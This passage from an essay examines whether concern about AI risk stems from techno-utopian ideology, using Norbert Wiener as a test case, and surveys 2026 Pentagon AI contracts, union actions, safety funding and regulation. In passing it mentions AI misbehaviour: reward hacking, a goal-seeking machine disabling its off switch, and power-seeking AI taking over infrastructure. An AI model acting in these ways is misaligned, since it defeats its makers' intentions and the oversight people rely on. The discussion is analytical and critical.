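Gebru and Torres's paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024, extended the critique by tracing a lineage of seven movements, which its acronym names. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives as examples indefinitely long lives and a sense of echolocation. Barbrook and Cameron called the extropians a cult. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to transform the world, and cosmists hope that humanity will spread through space and merge with its machines. The rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's writings on how to think clearly. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the money they have, and longtermists give priority to the far future.

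Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build AGI rests on values from Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to improve the human race by controlling who had children. They trace the link through transhumanism, a word that the biologist Julian Huxley popularized in 1957, soon before he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In their account, a second wave of eugenics replaced controlled breeding with technologies such as genetic engineering. They think that old attitudes such as racism and contempt for disabled people survive in the movement to build AGI. They write that the movement's systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while its members use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

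The paper's abstract does not mention Wiener, and he belonged to none of the seven movements. His views are mixed evidence on this charge. He dreaded the indefinite life that transhumanists hope for, but his remark about deformed babies is very close to the attitude that Gebru and Torres condemn.

The charge that AI risk concern descends from techno-utopianism is strong for some of its founders. Nick Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky wrote for the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. These associations weaken Alexander's claim that the worry did not come from Silicon Valley. He argued that Bostrom worked in Oxford and that Yudkowsky, as far as he remembered, lived in Chicago, but their associations matter more than their locations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which is not hostile to AI safety,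 also traces the field to these two men and stresses the influence of effective altruism.

The charge is weaker against everyone else. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made present-day AI possible, left Google in 2023 to warn about it, and his concern can be explained without transhumanism. In its digest of the TESCREAL paper for general readers, Globaia notes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. It adds that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build AGI. Evidence about the people in that race is only indirect evidence about the people who fear it.

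Utopia matters most to the charge of content. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the Earth could still support 10¹⁶ human lives in the future. He reasoned that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, would then be worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. A person who accepts this sum will rank a tiny change in the odds of extinction above almost any present injustice, and the result depends on how many future people he expects. The critics are right to see an assumption about a glorious future in this reasoning.

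Concern about AI risk does not depend on counting future people. A 1 percent chance that AI kills the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Much of the technical work does not even assume a risk of extinction. *Mind the Gap!* lists the problems that set the field's research agenda in 2016, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted. Arthur Samuel, who was neither a transhumanist nor worried about extinction, had foreseen the same fault in his checkers program in 1959.

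Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build an all-knowing system. A defined task is much easier to test, though Wiener's bottle factory shows that it is not safe in itself. Many people who fear extinction would welcome this advice.

### Boosters, doomers and the wish to slow down

The most common reply to the acronym is that it lumps together people who disagree. Brennan doubts that the label is very informative about Silicon Valley. Some effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and have no opinion about space travel. The sharpest disagreement is over AI itself. Effective accelerationists want to build AGI as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for an international ban on building superintelligence. A successful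 ban would stop the leading AI companies from making the product they are all pursuing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ideology exists to serve them.

Torres answers this in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which traces AI's boosters and its doomers to "common origins". DAIR quotes Torres as saying of effective altruism and effective accelerationism that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". Both hope that technology will one day let a transformed humanity live among the stars, but they disagree about how dangerous it will be to get there. This is fair to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who hope for such a future if people can make AI safe. It does not describe people who worry about AI risk but don't want humanity transformed. A shared hope for the distant future may also matter less than a disagreement about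 what to do now.

Three books published in 2025 developed the critics' case. In *More Everything Forever*, the astrophysicist Adam Becker argued that Silicon Valley's plans for space colonies, immortality and superintelligence are bad science that flatters very rich men. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* treated predictions of paradise and of doom as two kinds of hype for the same products. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* compared OpenAI to a colonial empire and reported on Kenyan workers who sorted disturbing text to make its systems safer. Their work supports Barbrook and Cameron's prediction that the mechanical slave would still depend on human labor.

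Hao's history also supports the charge about function, because fear of AI helped create the companies racing to build it. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. In 2023 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to speed up AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky intended the opposite. The same year, Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and also founded an AI company. Wanting to slow AI does not clear a person of the charge, because the charge concerns results.

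Some AI experts make the same points as the critics. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked them for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought people looked for rogue AI and missed slow damage such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons that make war more likely. A third complained that people ruled catastrophe out as impossible. These are selected answers, so they don't show how common such opinions are.

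### Distraction and the companies' own rules

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that this kind of criticism had received wide press attention but that hardly any scholars had developed it systematically. In June 2023, a month after Hinton's resignation, Gebru had similarly questioned how much serious attention worries about extinction deserved.

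Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms in 2025 survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read about extinction became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the public can hold both fears. It is weaker evidence about legislators and company boards, who have limited time and whose attention the critics care about most.

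*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, makes a more precise version of the charge. It examines the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. Under these frameworks, if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability, the company must add protections before going further. The frameworks set these conditions for catastrophes, so a model might wrongly reject Black loan applicants a million times without obliging the company to act. *Whose Safety?* calls such harms "architecturally absent" from the frameworks.

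This is the best evidence for the charge of function, because anyone can check it against the companies' documents. A defender can reply that discrimination law covers the loan applicants and that a fire code is no worse for ignoring burglary. The reply works only where the law is strong enough to make companies act. The paper attributes the omission to the ideas behind AI safety. It adds that the movement claims its utopia will free all of humanity, and it follows the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter in arguing that the movement's idea of the human being leaves out Black people. The omission would be a fault even if transhumanism had not influenced the frameworks' writers.

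The table sorts the charges by author. Only Gebru and Torres and *Whose Safety?* mainly criticize the culture around AGI. None of the five bases its argument mainly on money, although *Whose Safety?* mentions overlapping funding networks.

| Critic | Charges | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Barbrook and Cameron | Descent, content and function, against digital optimism | *Wired*, books and the history of public funding |
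| Turner | Descent, of digital optimism | Detailed historical sources on Brand's network |
| Chiang | Content; rejects interest | Likeness between imagined AIs and startups |
| Gebru and Torres | Descent, content and function | History of seven movements and their members |
| *Whose Safety?* | Descent, content and function | Companies' published safety frameworks |

### What a family history can prove

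Defenders of AI risk concern often answer all of this by saying that the origins of an idea do not settle whether it is true. They are right, but origins can still matter to people who rely on the judgment of others. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and then hears that many AI researchers fear it. If researchers would be 80 percent likely to fear a real danger and 20 percent likely to fear an imaginary one, her estimate should rise to

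(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31 percent.

Now suppose the critics convince her that the researchers' culture would have made them afraid 80 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real. Her estimate becomes 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72), or 10 percent, which is where she started. The researchers' fear is then no evidence either way. But her estimate has not fallen, so the critics have not shown that the danger is imaginary. She would still have to consider the researchers' arguments, and she might also look for someone outside their culture who had reached the same conclusion, as Wiener had.

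Barbrook made a similar concession about his own essay. Cameron had once belonged to a Trotskyist group, and Barbrook wrote that many readers took the essay as a Leninist attempt to defeat the ruling class by discrediting its ideas. But the two men were following Marx and Engels, who thought that ideas were a symptom of class rule, shaped by material conditions. Denunciation could not refute *Wired*'s best argument, that Americans really were building the internet on the West Coast, so Europeans would have to build something better.

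Critics can also argue that concern about AI risk serves AI companies even if the risk is real. A company that sells burglar alarms gains from fear of burglars, and burglars exist. Its customers may still object if it writes the town's policing plan and leaves out every crime that an alarm cannot detect. Similarly, an AI company might be right about the danger of extinction and still use that danger to decide which harms count. A critic who argues this needs to show what the companies have gained, but does not need to trace anyone's ideas to the eugenicists.

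## Military contracts, unions and corporate interests in AI safety today

AI companies' gains and losses from dealing with armies, unions and lawmakers are better evidence of the companies' interests than the origins of their ideas. These dealings can also be compared with Wiener's, and the closest parallels are to his refusal of military work in 1947.

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage and help identify targets. More than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also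 appealed to Google's business interests, warning that the project would damage its brand and make it harder to hire good people.

Several employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". This was less than the employees had asked for. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Pichai said Google would continue noncombat work for the military, such as search and rescue, and did not specify how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

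On February 4, 2025, Google dropped its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In the company's announcement, *Responsible AI*, two executives wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI and that companies should help to support national security, but they did not mention the promises. The old principles had excluded some products whatever their benefits. Google would now judge for itself whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks". EPIC, an American privacy organization, called the new language vague in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

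The employees' victory ended Google's work on Maven but did not stop the project. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the data company Palantir now sells Maven, and the military has used it, with support from Anthropic's AI model Claude, to select targets in the Iran conflict. Wiener had expected that others would do the work he refused.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

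In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

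The documents also show that the military wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. A commander has reason to want a model that rarely refuses, and so does a ruler who intends to misuse it.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had worked closely with the military. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The military used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It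 reportedly also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that cites Al Jazeera).

The Pentagon then insisted that its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Amodei refused on February 26, 2026, and gave different reasons for each of the two uses he would not allow:

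- Mass surveillance of Americans. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, so Amodei thought the law had fallen behind the technology.
- Fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human being. Amodei thought current AI was too unreliable for this. He added that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

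This refusal was much narrower than Wiener's. Wiener withheld his work because he distrusted the people who would use it, while Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. In a later statement, Anthropic repeated that operational decisions belonged to the military, and Amodei apologized for a leaked internal post about the dispute. Apart from his two exceptions, Amodei's position is closer to Henry Aiken's. Aiken, who opposed Wiener in the 1950 Harvard debate, thought scientists should defer to the government.

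The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated its product as essential to it. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries.

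OpenAI made its own agreement within days. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* lists three uses that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, so that nobody could install them in a drone, and would keep control of its safety filters. These technical limits may work better than a contract clause, because in classified work a company may never learn that the customer has broken one. But the agreement bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control, so a change in policy would also change that limit.

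*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's deal led to staff protests, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

Google signed a contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. On the same day, more than 600 employees, many of them from its AI laboratory DeepMind, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to reject all classified work, arguing that Google could not know how the military was using its models in that work. The contract says that Google's AI "is not intended for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told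 reporters that this wording means only that such uses would be unwelcome, so the Pentagon could go ahead with them without breaking the contract. Amos Toh of New York University's Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to approve each decision to fire.

The table compares the terms that each company accepted or refused in 2026.

| Company | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Safety filters | What followed |
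|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused both uses | Company keeps its restrictions | Government blacklisting and two lawsuits |
| OpenAI | Three stated limits, within "lawful" use | Company keeps control | Boycotts, a resignation and an apology |
| Google | Limits stated as intentions, with no veto | Company adjusts them at the government's request | Staff protests |

xAI also accepted "all lawful use", and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. Google could therefore tell its staff that it was doing only what its competitors did.

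Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, and called the result "shameful". Turner is known in AI safety for mathematical work on why machines would tend to seek power for many different goals, so he is an example of someone who worries about loss of control and also opposes misuse by the powerful. In June, a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts and considered the decision "unavoidable", according to Collins (2026) in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.

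The protest had grown to about a thousand signatures by May, a quarter of the number in 2018, and Google did not change course. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune why the staff were in a weaker position. After Maven, Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs made people more afraid for their jobs. Technology workers had never organized much because employers had treated them well, and now the companies hoped that AI might replace some engineers. Wiener treated weapons and automation as separate dangers, but at Google automation has made it harder for workers to refuse to help with weapons.

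### Anthropic in court

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled largely in its favor. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her calling the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. In its memorandum, the department had listed Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level. Anthropic also had no chance to correct what the judge called a basic misunderstanding of how its technology worked.

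On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a model with too many restrictions might shut down and make a military operation fail. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid its contractors to use it in Defense Department work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

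According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. But the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates to it.

The majority had a point, because a commander cannot easily plan an operation around a system that may refuse an order halfway through. But every company that trains a model can influence it, and most build in some restrictions, so under the majority's reasoning the Pentagon could blacklist almost any AI supplier it disagreed with. Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It said the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so far that it could cover any government contractor.

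Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Anthropic's supporters included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians, who said the company's position agreed with Church teaching. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to one, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

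Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank close to Trump sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic and cited the company's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. This counts against the charge that AI risk concern functions to serve corporate interests, since an opponent used Anthropic's warnings as a reason to take business away from the company.

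Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. But on November 19 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a listing, and the shares rose 17 percent on the first day. A refusal can therefore be sincere and expensive and still leave a company richer than before. Wiener, who had no shares to sell, lost influence over his own field because of his refusal.

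### Unions and politicians of the left

Most unions today bargain over how employers use AI, much as Reuther's union did over automation in the 1950s, rather than take either of the two courses Wiener offered him. Film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating AI text as source material. Screen actors also struck that year and won the right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital copy of them. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and later won a contract that keeps fully automated terminals out of their ports.

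Unions have had less success with legislation. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, supported California bills to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 he vetoed a bill sponsored by the state's labor federation that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. The bills would have kept a person in charge of the machine, as Wiener recommended for translation and medicine, although the unions' main concern was the power of employers.

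In December 2023 the AFL-CIO formed a partnership with Microsoft, in which the company briefs union leaders on AI and hears workers' opinions about its design. It is the closest equivalent to the council of scientists and union leaders that Wiener and Reuther never managed to set up. But Microsoft has a commercial interest in AI, whereas Wiener offered independent advice without payment.

AI safety groups and unions have worked together only occasionally. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it. In London, about 300 DeepMind employees reportedly sought to join the Communication Workers Union in 2025, partly because Google had dropped its pledge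 not to use AI for weapons. If they succeed, they will have the kind of organization that Laura Nolan thought technology workers lacked.

Left-wing politicians have mostly talked about jobs. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, published a staff report in October 2025 claiming that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. His staff relied on ChatGPT to judge which jobs were at risk, so the figure deserves little trust. Like the electricians who struck for a 25-hour week in the 1960s, Sanders wants workers to get part of the gain from automation as free time, and he proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. In 2025 he also told an interviewer that very knowledgeable people worried that humans would be unable to control AI.

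People on both the left and the right worry about losing control of AI, however. In September 2025 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a Senate bill to have the federal government test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. The next month, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

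### Who pays for AI safety

The best evidence for the charge that financial interests influence AI safety is that some of its donors also invest in AI. The field's largest private funder has been Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading donor to effective altruism, invested about $500 million in Anthropic from his cryptocurrency businesses, which collapsed that November.

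Some of the people who paid for research into the dangers of AI also owned part of a company that was building it. This gave them a reason to prefer remedies that such a company could accept. Their stake does not show that they invented the danger, and their money has also supported efforts the companies opposed. For example, Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, a bill OpenAI opposed.

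Governments now also fund part of the research. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the body that became its AI Security Institute. A researcher who avoided government and corporate money as Wiener did would find it hard to study the most advanced models, which belong to a few companies.

### Binding rules

The companies have disagreed about regulation. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before he signed it. OpenAI asked him to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European arrangements.

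The disagreement soon reached elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. A national law could be stricter than the state laws or replace them with something weaker, so this call alone does not show that OpenAI had changed its position.

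Critics on the right see Anthropic's support for regulation as serving corporate interests, much as critics on the left see talk of extinction. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. SB 53 is poor evidence for this, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which include Anthropic but not its small competitors.

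A better objection from the left is that the law changed little for the largest companies, which were already publishing safety frameworks when it began to require them. The law also builds on the frameworks that *Whose Safety?* criticized for leaving out discrimination.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and the companies endorsed it. The doubt about speed that Wiener raised at the end of his 1960 article now had support inside the industry. On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of their progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for anyone else.

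Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Supporters can say that these companies were offering to limit the product their value depends on, which few businesses do. The offer is some evidence that their concern is sincere and not only a way to sell AI. Critics can reply that an agreement on speed among the leading companies would also protect them from one another and from newcomers, and would leave them in charge of the technology. Such an agreement resembles the unstable coalitions in Wiener's account of the market, and he would have expected it to fail unless someone outside could enforce it. The promise about evaluators is easier to check, because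 outsiders can report whether a company has let them in and what it has allowed them to see.

### Political views in the field

Surveys do not support the idea that people in AI safety are mostly free-market enthusiasts. In the 2019 effective altruism survey, about 72 percent of about 2,500 respondents placed themselves on the left or center left, and about 3 percent on the right or center right. That survey covered the whole movement, including people who work on poverty and animal welfare. A 2024 survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers by the technology company AE Studio found hardly any conservatives.

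Respondents volunteered for both surveys, so the percentages may not be typical of the field. "Left" is also a broad label in the United States, where a person may vote for Democrats, support higher taxes on the rich and still own shares in an AI company. Neither result shows how many respondents would refuse a military contract or join a union, the political questions on which Wiener differed most from his colleagues.

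## Does Wiener's example answer the charge?

Wiener's life suggests a short argument against the critics:

1. Wiener feared that people would lose control of learning machines.
2. He opposed militarism and the power of business, and he did not expect machines to bring about an ideal society.
3. Therefore the fear of losing control does not depend on pro-capitalist techno-utopianism.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a reply to Gebru and Torres or to earlier critics. People who call Wiener the "original alarmist" about AI, as in Freethink, want readers to laugh at the alarm. Adamson admires Wiener's politics but uses them to bring engineers and the left closer together.

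### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of 1949 and of the years from 1959 on. In 1954 Wiener called the governing machine helpless by itself, and a critic could quote him. But the argument needs only a time when he held both the fear and the politics. He held both in 1949, when he wrote to Reuther and drafted his article for the *New York Times*, and again in *God & Golem, Inc.*

It is less clear that Wiener feared what people fear now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers to find the unstated assumptions behind predictions of an AI catastrophe. They describe a debate about AI as a potentially autonomous agent, in which power-seeking machines take over critical infrastructure or even all of humanity. In Wiener's examples of the bottle factory and the war machine, people put the machines in charge themselves and find out too late what they are doing. Only his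 remarks about slaves and Samuel Butler come close to the newer fear, and they are the weakest part of his 1960 article. Alan Turing is a better example, since he predicted in 1951 that machines would take control and had no more to do with Silicon Valley than Wiener did.

The second premise needs some qualification. Wiener asked for war work in 1940 and turned against the military only after the atomic bombs. He could imagine a decent corporation, and Pinker points out that he called himself "a participant in a liberal outlook". But he thought free-market theory "simple-minded", which still put him far from the faith that Barbrook and Cameron found in *Wired*.

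Wiener was also more interested in improving the human body than this premise suggests. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, he described an artificial hand controlled by electrical signals from the muscles left in the forearm. Pressure gauges in its fingers could set off vibrators on the skin of the stump, giving the wearer back a kind of touch. He then wrote of "a prosthesis of parts which we do not have", such as a ship's depth sounder, which finds obstacles by their echoes as a dolphin does. Ozy Brennan's example of a transhumanist wish was a sense of echolocation. Wiener shared this interest in extending the body but did not expect it to perfect society, and the prospect of indefinite life terrified him.

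### What one earlier case can refute

The conclusion follows if "depend" means that nobody could have the fear without the ideology, because Wiener had the one without the other. But his example does not refute the claim that techno-utopianism produced today's movement, just as a nonsmoker's lung cancer does not show that smoking had nothing to do with smokers' cancers.

The major critics have mostly made the second claim. Gebru and Torres trace the origins of the wish to build AGI, and they can point to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's memberships. Chiang comes closest to the first claim, because he argued that technologists who fear AI are describing their own companies. Wiener is a difficulty for that explanation, because he had the same fear and did not have a company.

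Even if Wiener had influenced the founders of the AI risk movement, that would not refute the charge that the movement descends from pro-capitalist techno-utopianism. People can adopt an idea without the politics that went with it, as Stewart Brand's circle did with cybernetics.

If Wiener anticipated the founders of AI risk concern without influencing them, his agreement with them is stronger evidence of the danger, because they reached the same conclusion separately. Defenders of AI risk concern therefore have to choose, for any particular writer, between citing Wiener as an influence and citing him as independent confirmation.

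The citations suggest that Wiener anticipated the founders of the AI risk movement and had some influence on later academics such as Stuart Russell. The charge that concern about AI risk descends from pro-capitalist techno-utopianism therefore holds for some of the founders. It is much weaker for researchers who learned of the problem from Russell's work, and it is wrong as a history of the idea.

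### When an origin counts against an idea

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false merely from its origin. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan gives an example in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* from the ancient Greek thinker Xenophanes, who said that horses would draw gods that looked like horses. His remark suggests that the Greeks gave their gods human form out of vanity, but it doesn't prove that the gods look different.

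The fallacy mattered politically in the 1930s. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, separated the question of how someone arrived at a theory from the question of whether there are good reasons for it, so a theory's origin could not by itself refute it. He drew this distinction in a book he wrote in exile in Istanbul, after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan reports that he seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

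A more careful critic can argue that the process behind a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, so the believer doesn't know it to be true. Srinivasan doubts that even this argument works, for two reasons.

First, the two sides will not agree on what the process was. In her example, a critic says that she is a feminist because of leftist indoctrination, and she answers that she has reflected on women's experiences. Nobody can settle which description is right without first deciding whether feminism is right. Similarly, a critic may say that a researcher fears AI because he spent his youth on an internet forum, and the researcher may answer that he has thought about why a goal-seeking machine might disable its off switch.

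Her second reason is that the method also undermines its user's own views. Critics of AI risk concern also got their opinions from particular teachers and political movements, and might have thought otherwise with a different education.

Srinivasan does think that such histories can make people uncomfortable. Someone who learns that he might easily have believed the opposite has to suppose that he was lucky in his upbringing. Similarly, a person who fears AI because of what he read on LessWrong has to suppose that he was lucky to find the forum when most educated people did not. Wiener's example helps him a little, because it suggests that finding the forum was not essential to reaching a similar conclusion. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, did so in 1949 from fairy tales and automatic control.

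Origins do sometimes matter. *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons* (Queloz 2018) calls some practices "genetically justified", meaning that their authority is supposed to rest on how they came about. One example is the Catholic doctrine that today's clergy have their authority through an unbroken line of popes and bishops going back to the Apostles. A historian who found a break in the line would damage that claim, whereas finding out who first proved a theorem doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

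When someone asks the public to worry about AI because the experts are worried, the experts' background and income are relevant, but if he explains how a machine could meet its measure of success and still do harm, people can check the reasoning themselves. Yudkowsky accepted much the same distinction in *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay for rationalists. He wrote that people may distrust those with untrustworthy motives "if they cannot present arguments independent of their own authority". He also advised readers to be suspicious of attacks on the origins of beliefs they already dislike.

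Defenders of AI risk concern should be equally suspicious of a flattering origin for a belief they like. Calling Wiener the founder of AI safety implies that the field descends directly from him, and the citations show no unbroken line. His good character doesn't make his warning true either. He was just as principled when he told Reuther that mass unemployment might come within two years, and it didn't.

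Defenders may also have gone looking for a predecessor they could admire. Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that half of all computing pioneers would have feared a real danger and a fifth would have feared an imaginary one. If she picks one pioneer at random and finds that he was afraid, her estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.05 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 22 percent.

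But suppose a friend searches through twelve pioneers and tells her only that at least one was afraid. If the pioneers made up their minds separately, the chance of finding one who feared an imaginary danger is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 percent. The chance of finding one who feared a real danger is almost 100 percent. Her estimate then rises only to

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.93) ≈ 11 percent.

Wiener deserves more weight than someone found this way, because he founded the study of control and was an obvious person to ask. But a fair count also has to include Arthur Samuel, who knew the checkers program better than anyone and was not worried.

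### Interest and function

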